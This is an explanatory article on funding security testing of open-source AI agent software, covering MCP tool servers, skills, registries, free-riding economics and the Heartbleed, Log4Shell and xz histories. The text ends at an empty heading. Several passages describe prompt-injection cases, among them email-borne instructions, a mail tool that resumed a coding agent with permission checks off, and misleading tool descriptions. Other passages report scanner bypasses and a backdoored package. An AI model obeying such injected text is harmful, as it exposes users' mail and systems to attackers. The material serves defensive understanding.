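# Who pays for security testing of open-source AI agent software

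## What is open-source agent software, and what does testing its security involve?

Open-source agent software lets a language model act on a computer or an online account, and anyone may run, read and change the software without paying. A language model alone only returns text, but agent software lets it read files, query a database, run commands or send mail. Finding and repairing the software's security flaws takes skilled people's time. Working out who does this is harder than for most programs, because one request to an agent can run through code from several unrelated owners.

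When a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, the request goes first to an agent framework, software that lets a language model plan steps, call tools and act on a computer or account. LangChain is a well-known open-source example. The framework has no access to the mailbox, so it relies on a tool server, a program that offers an agent functions such as reading files, querying a database or, in this case, fetching mail. The two communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before then, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers had to build a separate connection for every new data source.

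*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the steps in a tool call. The framework sends the model its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, each with a plain-language description supplied by whoever wrote the tool server. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and returns its name with the parameters to use, such as a date range. The framework then makes the call, receives the messages and passes them back to the model, which writes the summary. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the program in the middle the host. The host keeps a separate connection to each tool server, so that no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server.

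If the user also wants the summary laid out in a particular way, they can add a skill, a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with one file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. The agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills at startup. When a task matches a skill's description, the agent reads the full instructions and may run the scripts. The user probably found both the skill and the mail tool server in a registry, a public catalogue from which users install such add-ons. Some registries, such as npm, store the code themselves, while others, such as mcp.so, mostly link to code stored elsewhere.

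### Where an attacker can get in

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes traditional threats that AI amplifies from new attacks. Examples of both have appeared in mail tool servers.

The traditional flaws are often simple. A tool in one server, mail-mcp-bridge, cleans up temporary folders, which it identifies by message ID. VulDB's *Submit #803096* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, shows that an ID containing "../" made the tool delete a folder outside its own cache, a flaw called path traversal. According to GitLab's *GHSA-63gr-g7jc-v8rg* (2026), another server, @agenticmail/mcp, had no authentication in its web mode, so anyone who could reach the port could send it commands, which it ran with its own master key. A third tool, gemini-mcp-tool, was open to command injection, in which a program passes outside text to the operating system and part of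 the text runs as a command. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0755* (2026) describes how stray characters in a prompt could cause this on Windows.

Programmers have known about all of these for decades, but agents change who can reach them, because the parameters now come from a model that reads text from strangers. An attacker can put instructions into an ordinary email and wait for the agent to read it. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a coding error in the usual sense, though careless design makes it much worse. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57495*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an example in AgenticMail's software. Any outside email that reached a certain inbox caused the software to resume the operator's coding agent with permission checks switched off, and the software pasted the email's sender, subject and preview straight into the agent's prompt.

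Attackers can also use tool descriptions, because the model reads them. Li and Gao showed that a misleading description can lead a model to choose an attacker's tool or read a file of passwords, even when the server's code contains nothing malicious. Model Context Protocol (2025), the standard's earlier specification, classes such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but that rule doesn't help users decide which servers to trust.

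A package that is safe at first can also become malicious in a later update. The package postmark-mcp, which posed as the official tool server of the Postmark email service, had 15 clean versions, according to SC Media. In September 2025, its publisher added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing message to an outside address. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. Koi Security, which discovered the change, pointed out that the agent had no way of noticing it because messages were still sent as requested.

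Registries do little to stop such attacks. The security company OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it got a harmless test package into 9 of 11 registries. Attackers can also publish under an existing name. Li and Gao found owners' access tokens in public configuration examples, as well as links to abandoned accounts whose names anyone could register again. Once installed, a local tool server runs with the same privileges as the program that launched it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) tells developers to warn users about this.

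### How people test it

Static scanning is the cheapest kind of testing. A scanner reads the code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a parameter that flows into a shell command. One person can scan thousands of projects this way, but most of the work is checking which warnings are real. Endor Labs, a company that sells such tools, found that 82% of 2,614 MCP projects use file operations prone to path traversal. Those projects could have the flaw, but the figure doesn't show how many do.

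Skills and tool descriptions are harder to scan because they are written in prose. Snyk's *apple-mail* (2026), the result of an automatic check on a mail skill in the skills.sh registry, carries a medium-risk warning because the skill reads email from strangers. The warning is accurate, but it applies to every skill that reads a mailbox, and no maintainer can patch the risk away. Attackers can also get past these scanners. The security firm Trail of Bits bypassed the malicious-skill detector of the ClawHub registry, Cisco's skill scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh.

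Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes. People write a harness beforehand, a small program that delivers the input to the right function, and sort the crashes by cause afterwards. Fuzzing is very good at finding memory errors in code that parses complicated formats, but many tool servers are short JavaScript or Python programs, in which such errors are rare. It is also much less useful for finding the mail-mcp-bridge flaw, because deleting the wrong folder does not crash anything, and a fuzzer will detect the mistake only if the tester has written a check for it. Fuzzing is starting to take less labour. Trail of Bits reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in one day, where skilled researchers once needed weeks.

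In a manual audit, specialists spend a fixed period reading a project's code and design. They can spot what is missing, such as a permission check nobody wrote, and they usually run scanners and fuzzers too. Montezary, managing director of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits, described in a 2026 talk how much of the work is administrative, such as finding audit firms, comparing their proposals, signing contracts and keeping everyone on schedule. Many projects are run by one person who has no bank account for the purpose. Maintainers, the people who review changes and publish releases, also have to give their time. Because money is short, auditors normally cover only the riskiest parts of a project, and they review only the code that exists at the time. An audit of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 could not have found its backdoor, which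 was added in that version.

Live testing starts the program and attacks it. Pluto Security did this with the tool server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Its researchers set up a fake CircleCI service, ran the published tool server unmodified against it and sent one request with a poisoned file name. The server passed on the injected command word for word. Live testing shows whether a suspected flaw is real, and it catches mistakes that appear only in a particular configuration, like AgenticMail's open port. It also suits prompt injection, where the tester plants instructions in a message and sees what the agent does. Models do not answer the same way each time, so Li and Gao ran every experiment five times for each pairing of application and model. Passing a test with one model is weak evidence that the agent would pass with another. Testers have to build a safe copy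 of the program's surroundings, with test accounts and false data, and think of attacks to try, because live testing covers only the attacks they try.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. They can find many kinds of problems, including unusual combinations of tools that no scanner looks for. A bounty doesn't guarantee coverage, because outsiders choose what to examine and may all choose the same well-known project. They work unpaid until someone accepts a report. The sponsor also needs people to read every report, valid or not.

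### From a flaw to an installed fix

A flaw can take a long time to fix after somebody finds it, even when a company maintains the software. This happened with Anthropic's official tool server for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* gives the dates.

A researcher at Cyata, which sells security controls for agents, was reading the server's code to learn how it worked and found that one of its settings had no effect. The setting was meant to confine the server to one project folder, but the code never checked requests against it. Cyata reported this privately on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software owners. The report then went through triage, which decides whether a flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. It came back a day later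 marked "informative", which in practice means that nobody plans to act on it.

So the finders kept working and discovered that the server passed text directly to Git's command line. This let an attacker overwrite files and, in combination with a tool for writing files, run code. They sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. By 17 December the flaws had a fix and three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws. The patch rejects arguments that begin with a dash and checks that the rest refer to something that exists in the repository, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622*, which credits the reporter by name. Anthropic also removed one risky tool, git_init, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported when the flaws became public on 20 January. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* dates the removal to a September release,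 so some users may have had that part of the fix months before the reason for it was public.

Every user then had to install version 2025.12.18, because neither Cyata nor Anthropic could do it for them. Those who installed it promptly soon had to update again, because version 2026.1.14 fixed another path traversal flaw in the same server.

Cyata paid the researchers who found the problem and did much of the persuading, and its account mentions no bounty. Anthropic's staff triaged the report, wrote the patch and released the fix. In a small project, one maintainer does all the work that Anthropic's staff did, often in public. The person who found the mail-mcp-bridge flaw described it in a public GitHub issue and sent it to VulDB on 12 April 2026; VulDB accepted it 17 days later. The maintainer produced a fixed version, 1.3.4. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw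 in *CVE-2026-7386 Detail* (2026), but in June the database still had no severity assessment of its own.

Other flaws are made public without a fixed version for users to look for. A Gmail tool server called mcp-google-workspace received a patch for a flaw in how it saves files, but the project does not number its releases, so CIRCL's *CVE-2026-10277 (GCVE-0-2026-10277)* (2026) cannot list a fixed version. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that passes researchers' findings to software vendors, reported a flaw in one product's handling of MCP settings in July 2025, followed up in November and published in January. It had no fix to recommend and advised only restricting use of the product.

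Funding for testing tends to cover only the early steps of this process. A scanning contract buys a list of warnings, a bounty pays the finder, and an audit fee pays the auditors, only some of whom help with the fixes. OSTIF chooses teams that help write fixes, and Montezary says well over 90 percent of its findings get fixed. Even then, a maintainer has to review the patch and publish the release, and users have to notice it.

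### Who owns the projects

Open-source licences usually give no one the right to demand that work. Snyk's *apple-mail-mcp* describes a fairly typical tool server, which lets an agent read, search and send Apple Mail messages. The server has a single maintainer and uses the MIT licence. Like most open-source licences, the MIT licence supplies the code "as is", disclaiming liability for damage and any warranty that the software works or is fit for a purpose. The maintainer therefore hasn't promised to test the server and isn't obliged to fix it.

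Whether anyone does the security testing depends on what kind of owner the project has. Volunteers work in their spare time, while a company has paid staff and often sells something alongside the free code. In the release announcement of Model Context Protocol (2026), Manufact describes its open-source framework, mcp-use, and a cloud service on which it hosts thousands of tool servers. The people behind FastMCP, another open-source framework, also run a management platform called Horizon. Such companies have customers who would leave after a bad breach, so they have a reason to look after the free code too, at least where the paid product depends on it.

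A foundation-run project belongs to a non-profit body that can hold money and sign contracts with auditors. MCP is now one of these projects. *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025) notes that the MCP specification had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which *MCP Is Growing Up* (AAIF, 2026) identifies as a Linux Foundation project. But the move covered only the standard, and anyone can write a tool server that follows it without joining the foundation or asking it for a review. A user whose agent reads their email may well rely on a protocol backed by a foundation, a framework backed by a company, and a mailbox program maintained by one volunteer.

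## Why does no user have enough reason to pay alone?

When one firm pays to test and repair an open-source tool server, the server becomes safer for everyone who uses it. Economists call a good like this a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who didn't pay. Users tend to buy too little of such a good because each hopes to benefit from somebody else's payment, a problem known as free riding.

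### An invented example

Suppose 500 firms use the same tool server, and each has a 5% chance every year of an attack through it that would cost $40,000. Each firm can expect to lose $2,000 a year. An audit that includes fixes costs $50,000 and halves the chance of an attack. It saves each firm $1,000 a year and all of them together $500,000, ten times its price. But no firm will spend $50,000 on its own to save $1,000 a year.

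The firms could split the bill at $100 each. But a firm that refused would still get its $1,000 benefit as long as the others paid, so each has a reason to refuse. Just 51 firms could cover the cost and still gain slightly, though each would rather be among the 449 that pay nothing. The firms would also have to find each other, which is hard because the maintainer of a free tool server usually has no list of its users.

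If a firm with $3 million at stake also used the software, it would pay for the same audit alone. The audit would cost $50,000 and cut the firm's expected loss by $75,000, from $150,000 to $75,000. The other 500 firms would get their $500,000 benefit for free. Any firm with more than $2 million at stake would make the same choice.

One audit is still too few for the firms as a group. Suppose each further audit costs the same as the first and halves the remaining chance of an attack. A second audit would save the large firm only $37,500, which is less than its price, so the firm stops after one. For all 501 firms together, the second audit would save $287,500, the third $143,750 and the fourth about $72,000. The fifth would cost more than it saved, so the firms would buy four audits if they acted together.

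The large firm also decides what the auditors read. If it never uses the server's web mode, it has no reason to pay for a review of that mode's authentication, even if most of the small firms depend on it. The audit then reduces the small firms' risk by less than half. If the large firm switches to another product, the testing stops.

If AI tools brought the price of an audit with fixes below $1,000, every firm in the example would have reason to buy its own. But 500 firms might then send overlapping reports to one maintainer. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, describes a similar warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. AI tools find flaws and write code quickly, but maintainers still have to judge what arrives. Their time is also a shared resource that most users don't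 pay for.

### Varian's three cases

The economist Hal Varian modeled this problem in general terms in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Each user chooses how much effort to spend on making a system reliable. A user who values a working system at *v* and puts in *x* units of effort, at a cost of *c* per unit, gets a payoff of *P* × *v* − *c* × *x*, where *P* is the probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort raises *P* by less than the one before. *P* depends on how different users' efforts combine. Reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot).

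When security depends on total effort, a user adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. This happens when *v* × *P*′ = *c*, where *v* is the user's benefit, *P*′ is the gain in probability from that unit, and *c* is its cost. The user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most effort. Once that user has supplied it, nobody else gains by adding more, so that user supplies all of it. The best total for a group of two users is higher, because it counts both users' benefits: (*v*₁ + *v*₂) × *P*′ = *c*.

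If users are all alike, adding more of them raises the ideal effort but leaves the actual effort unchanged. With 5,000 small firms in the example instead of 500, an audit would save $5 million, but still no small firm would buy one.

Varian also finds that reliability is the same or lower when users decide one after another rather than at the same time. A user who decides first can commit to doing nothing, leaving the work to someone who cares less and will therefore do less. Two large companies that depend on the same framework could each hold back in this way.

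A single user also does all the work in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, however, nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful participant, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of care for everyone.

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore treat writing code as a weakest-link problem, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw. Testing, by contrast, may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers.

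Testing a large agent framework fits the total-effort case, because different testers find different flaws. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines a program with a million bugs, where an attacker finds one in a year of part-time work. A defender who has found 100,000 bugs has only a 10% chance of having found that one. Additional testers would remain useful for a long time in a program that size.

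Testing a small tool server is closer to a best-shot problem, where the result depends on the single best effort. Anderson notes that testers can find the bugs if the part that matters for security is small enough. One good auditor can read a few hundred lines properly, and a second will probably add little. Each user can therefore wait for somebody else to hire the first.

A registry is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone who installs five packages is exposed to the most careless of the five publishers, so extra testing of the best package does little to protect that user. A higher minimum standard would do more, but a publisher who adopts one alone pays for it while the user remains exposed to the others. Attackers can also choose the registry with the loosest checks. The basic weakest-link model also assumes that everybody wants the system to work, but a malicious publisher does not.

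### When someone else bears the loss

The example assumed that each firm suffers its own losses, but often the person who could prevent an attack isn't the one it hurts. Anderson expects trouble wherever this happens, and his best-known evidence comes from cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud than European ones, even though they spent less on security.

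Anderson also cites Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Mail agents create a similar problem. When postmark-mcp copied outgoing messages to an outside address, it exposed the private business of everyone whose details were in them, including people who had never installed it. A firm deciding whether to pay for an audit has little reason to count those people's losses unless the law requires it to.

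Software companies have another reason to put off security. When a product gains value as more people use it, the first company to grow large may win nearly the whole market. Anderson argues that the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is therefore perfectly rational. A company building a platform must also please the developers who write add-ons for it, and strict security makes their work harder.

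### Users cannot see the quality

A company might still invest in security if users rewarded it, but users would first have to be able to tell safe software from unsafe. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how badly a market can work when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car should then be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the average value falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers on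 average than they cost, so nobody trades.

Free software has no price that can fall, but its developers compete for users and attention. Someone comparing two mail servers can see their features and download counts more easily than their security, so a maintainer who spent three months on security has much less to show than one who spent them on new functions. A user could in principle check the open code, but checking it properly means doing the audit. The maintainer may not know how secure the code is either. Anderson and Moore point out that even software sellers often don't know this about their own products.

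Akerlof lists remedies including guarantees, brand names and licences for skilled workers. The MIT licence expressly excludes any guarantee. Brand names are more useful, since a well-known company has a reputation to lose, but an impostor can use its name, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did.

Certificates can fail as well. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the seller pays the evaluator. Anderson found that this encouraged sellers to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Website certificates had a similar problem. Anderson and Moore report research in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor. A registry that sells security badges to publishers could easily have the same problem.

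### How much is open-source software worth?

In a 2024 working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the value of widely used open-source software. *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) explains their method. They used a standard software cost formula to estimate that rewriting the code once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the estimated number of companies using it. This gave $8.8 trillion, the cost if every company had to write its own copy. They added this to the $3.4 trillion that companies already spent on software, and claimed that companies would spend about 3.5 times as much without open source.

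Whitacre's main objection is that if open source disappeared, companies wouldn't all write their own copies, since someone would write a replacement and sell it. The working paper tests this alternative in an appendix and gets only $177 million. Even with the original method, the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that counting lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, and that data on who uses the software are poor. The figures describe software in use at the end of 2020, before MCP existed.

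The $8.8 trillion is about 2,100 times the $4.15 billion because it counts the same code again for every company that uses it. The invented example adds up 500 savings of $1,000 in a similar way. Both totals can be large even if no single user has a reason to pay for the upkeep.

### What each party stands to gain

*The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) lists what volunteers get from their work: solutions to their own problems, enjoyment, recognition from other programmers and better job prospects. Career rewards are strongest when the right people can see the work. In a study the paper cites, Apache contributors who reached a high rank earned 14% to 29% more, while the volume of their contributions made little difference. Finding a flaw that no attacker ever used is harder to show an employer than building a new feature.

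Open-source contributors, both paid and unpaid, have spent little of their time on security. BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time* reports on an older survey of almost 1,200 contributors, more than half of whom were paid to develop open-source software. On average, they spent 2.27% of their time on security and had little desire to spend more. Maintainers, who carry more responsibility, have since reported that the share of their time spent on security rose from 4% in 2021 to 11% in 2024. Pay may help, as Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that the 60% of maintainers who are unpaid are less likely to follow important security and maintenance practices, with paid maintainers 55% more likely to do so. But unpaid maintainers more often work alone, so some of that difference may come from the size of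 their projects.

A venture-funded framework company that gives away its code and sells hosting is following a strategy that Lerner and Tirole compare to giving away the razor to sell the blades. Securing the free code protects the company's paying customers, but rivals can also use the improved code for free, so Lerner and Tirole expect company subsidies for open source to stay limited. Investors who want fast growth also push the company to release code first and fix it later.

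Corporate users are in the same position as the firms in the example, but they can also run a tool server in isolation or give it read-only access. These measures protect only the company that takes them, so nobody else can free ride on them, and the flaw remains for everyone else.

A company that has found and fixed a flaw has a good reason to share the fix, because otherwise it must keep its own modified copy of the code and merge in every new release. In a late-2025 survey by the Linux Foundation, organisations kept 86 such copies on average, each taking about 60 hours per release. The Linux Foundation's *オープンソースソフトウェア貢献への投資対効果（ROI）* (2026), a Japanese infographic on the survey, gives the total cost as $258,000 per release cycle, or $3,000 a copy. Free riding therefore probably discourages companies more from looking for flaws than from sharing fixes. Even so, 45% of organisations keep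 private copies, and 37% give security or compliance requirements as a reason.

The model developer gains a little from nearly every tool server, since each one makes its model more useful. This may make it the largest stakeholder in many projects, and helps explain why such companies give money and model credits to open-source security. But it has much more at stake in the protocol and the most popular servers than in any one of the thousands of small ones. Because MCP is an open standard, rival models also benefit from any repairs it pays for. While it is still trying to attract developers, it also has a reason, as platform companies usually do, not to burden them with strict checks.

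### Companies that invest anyway

In practice, companies contribute a lot to open-source software they could use for free. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* estimates that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year, extrapolating from the $1.7 billion its respondents reported. Labour by employees and contractors accounts for 86% of the contributions, and cash for the rest.

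Organisations that contribute to open-source software get private benefits in return. *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 72% of 567 organisations said they contributed, and 68% of respondents said that contributing made it easier to hire and keep staff. On average, respondents put their benefits at 2.5 times their costs. For foundation membership, the ratio was 4.8, mainly because of networking, marketing and brand recognition. Contributors can also add the features they want.

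These estimates come from people who chose to answer a survey for an organisation funded partly by membership fees. They are still good evidence that companies don't regard contributing as charity, but much weaker evidence that anyone will pay for security testing. Respondents put the benefits of using open source at 4.8 times the cost, and a company gets those benefits without contributing. Financial contributions, which include paying for audits, had a reported return of 2.4, lower than code and community work.

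Only 6% of respondents to the 2024 funding study called comprehensive security audits a priority. Of the $162 million that all respondents reported paying to outside recipients, 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations and projects, 4% (about $6.5 million) to maintainers, and 1% to bounties.

Companies that want to improve their reputation or hiring have reason to support projects that customers and job applicants have heard of. They may well pay for work on MCP itself or on a famous framework for these reasons, but are unlikely to pay for an audit of a mail server with one maintainer, because hardly anyone would notice. Wide use doesn't guarantee a project an income either. OpenSSL encrypted much of the web's traffic on a very small budget until 2014, when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in it.

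## What did Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor show about funding?

### Heartbleed and OpenSSL's $2,000 a year

Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim it was longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The mistake was in released versions for two years before Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it, and it became public in April 2014.

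OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy roughly 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, while OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, 11 developers gave much of their time to the project, and only one was employed on it full-time.

The project had other income, which Steve Marquess, who managed its money, described in an essay that Zeus News reproduced. His foundation sold the developers' time at $250 an hour, and about $100,000 of signed contracts were on hold because no qualified developer was free. But customers paid for things they needed themselves, such as a new feature or a US government certificate. With very few exceptions, their contracts didn't pay for code review, release management or general security work.

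It is hard to say whether OpenSSL would have caught the bug with more funding. The developers who knew the code best had almost no paid time to look for it. But Marquess pointed out that the developer who introduced the bug had co-written the specification for the feature, that the team had reviewed the code, and that large companies and academic researchers had missed the bug too. Even people with plenty of paid time didn't find it for two years.

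Donations arrived within days, and around 200 people gave a total of about $9,000 in one week, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Before the end of the month, the Linux Foundation had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected projects. Digital Trends lists 13 companies that each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. By the following year, commitments had reached about $5.5 million, according to eWeek (2015). The first grants went to OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol project (NTP), whose software synchronizes computers' clocks. The Linux Foundation (2014) also announced an audit of OpenSSL.

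By March 2015, OpenSSL had four full-time people. The Linux Foundation paid two of them for three years, and OpenSSL paid the others from donations and its own revenue. Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the extra labour was one reason so many fixes were coming out.

The initiative was less successful elsewhere. Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* reviewed it after three years, by which time it had listed more than 170 projects that might be at risk. Nicko van Someren, who spoke for the initiative, said there was more work than money to do it. It had funded both NTP and a hostile breakaway project, NTPsec, which left two understaffed, competing projects instead of one. The initiative renewed neither grant for 2017. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had a wider remit and company members.

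OpenSSL found a lasting income in support contracts rather than grants. OpenSSL (2023) recalled that the initiative's money was always going to be a stopgap, and that sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone. Support contracts have been its main source of income since 2020, and just over 70 of them paid for eight full-time consultants in 2023. Companies buy a contract to get fixes for old versions that OpenSSL has otherwise retired, or to reissue its government certificate under their own name, and they can't get either without paying. The maintainer of a small tool server that reads Apple Mail has little of that kind to sell.

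### Log4Shell and the cost of cleaning up

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In July 2013 an outside contributor submitted a feature that fetched data from another server, and the developers accepted it. The feature also responded to instructions inside the messages being logged. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login form, and once the program logged it, Log4j would fetch and run the attacker's code. Prompt injection also works by getting software to treat an outsider's text as a command.

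The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes how the flaw was reported and fixed. An engineer at Alibaba reported it privately on 24 November 2021. By 9 December, people were discussing it on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Log4j, released a fix the next day, earlier than planned. Researchers then found further flaws, so users had to update several times in one month.

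Log4j had a foundation behind it, with clear rules for reviewing and releasing code, but the foundation did not provide paid developers. Before Log4Shell, Apache Logging Services said on its *Log4j Support* page that nobody received a salary specifically for working on its projects. Some contributors worked on them as part of another job and others in their free time.

The board concluded that a focused review in 2013, by someone who understood the risks of the new feature, could have caught the problem. The volunteers had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the board that automated security testing would have missed it, but that an extensive audit might have found it. Matt Sicker, a maintainer, also argues in *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker*, his page asking for sponsors, that paid audits might have found it much sooner. This is probably right, but in 2013 a funder would have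 had to pick a logging library out of thousands of projects, and the reviewer would have had to take an interest in one optional feature.

Users' main expense in the clean-up was staff time. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 person-years of work. At the $300,000 per person-year that OpenSSF later used for budgeting, that comes to nearly $5 million. OpenSSF priced a code review with repairs at about $220,000, so the same money would have paid for around 22 reviews. The board gave no total for all users. It was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted.

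Much of the work was finding Log4j, because Apache keeps no list of users and other companies had built the library into products whose buyers didn't know it was there. Nearly four years after Apache released a fix, the flawed version still made up 13% of Log4j downloads, an OpenSSF official told Cybersecurity Dive.

Ralph Goers, one of Log4j's main developers, had three sponsors before the Log4Shell flaw became public. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reported that he had 58 shortly afterwards. Most were individuals rather than the companies that sold products containing his code.

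### A $150 million plan and $30 million in pledges

The White House brought technology companies and open-source foundations together in January 2022. Four months later, their plan, OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), set out ten programmes costing $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second. Specialists would review the code of 50 critical projects for $11 million, then 200 projects a year for $42 million. The plan also included an on-call team of 30 to 40 experts to help maintainers deal with serious reports. In the plan, Eric Brewer of Google explained that the team was needed because the industry was fairly good at finding flaws but usually had trouble getting anyone to fix them.

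Six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) pledged a little over $30 million (Linux Foundation, 2022), about a fifth of the $150 million target. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), OpenSSF's general manager, Brian Behlendorf, compared that target, which experts had put together in about three weeks, to an entrepreneur's first business plan. He had hoped for new kinds of funders, such as cyber insurers, but said such deals take a long time. OpenSSF could not immediately spend even the $30 million, because the companies expected it to come up with projects and prove their worth first.

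In 2025 Cybersecurity Dive asked what had become of the pledges, which it describes as services, infrastructure and personnel. Aeva Black, who had led open-source security work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Black said several of the companies moved developers from open-source security to AI tools after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it remained deeply involved. Google said it still invested substantially, and Amazon said it was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell, but none of the three gave a figure. Because the pledges included personnel, a company could reduce its contribution by reassigning a few people, and outsiders might never notice.

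In February 2022, OpenSSF started Alpha-Omega with money from Google and Microsoft. According to Behlendorf, it raised $7.5 million that year. The Alpha half gave about $2 million to organisations such as the Python Software Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation to build up security teams. Behlendorf hoped that these communities would come to value the teams and eventually pay for them. The Omega half was meant to scan the 10,000 most important projects for flaws and offer fixes in bulk.

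Germany's federal government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and it became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. The fund began supporting three Log4j maintainers in December 2023, two years after Log4Shell and more than ten years after the project accepted the flawed feature. Apache Logging Services' *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023) listed a new release system, modernised code and published lists of each release's components among the results, and said that many of the improvements would not have been feasible otherwise. The agency also paid about $777,000 for audits through OSTIF in 2023 and 2024. Three of the audited projects (logback, log4cxx and log4net) are logging libraries closely related to Log4j.

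### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidental bugs, but the xz backdoor came from an attacker who worked for more than two years to become a trusted developer on the project. xz is a compression program found on almost every Linux system, and for most of its history Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, without pay.

In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches. The next year several other accounts, probably run by the same attacker, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to hand over some control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and one from February 2024 contained a backdoor that let its author run commands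 on other people's machines through their remote-login service.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the xz backdoor in March 2024 while trying to work out why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. No security programme had asked him to look at xz. The backdoored versions had mainly reached early and test editions of a few Linux systems, so the damage was small.

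An audit might well have missed the xz backdoor. Before February 2024 there was no working backdoor to find. Afterwards, auditors would have had to notice the code hidden in test files that looked damaged, and the script that activated it. That script was only in the packaged release, and auditors normally read the public source code. They would also have reported anything suspicious privately to the maintainers, one of whom, Jia Tan, was the attacker. In July 2023 Jia Tan had also persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's free automated fuzzing service, to switch off a feature in its xz tests that the backdoor would later use.

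Collin needed a second maintainer whom he had reason to trust. A grant could have paid for one, and might have made it easier for him to ignore the complaints. But the attacker offered the same work for free and did it well. To an overstretched maintainer, an attacker who sends useful patches looks like a volunteer or a company donating labour.

### Do funded projects have better security?

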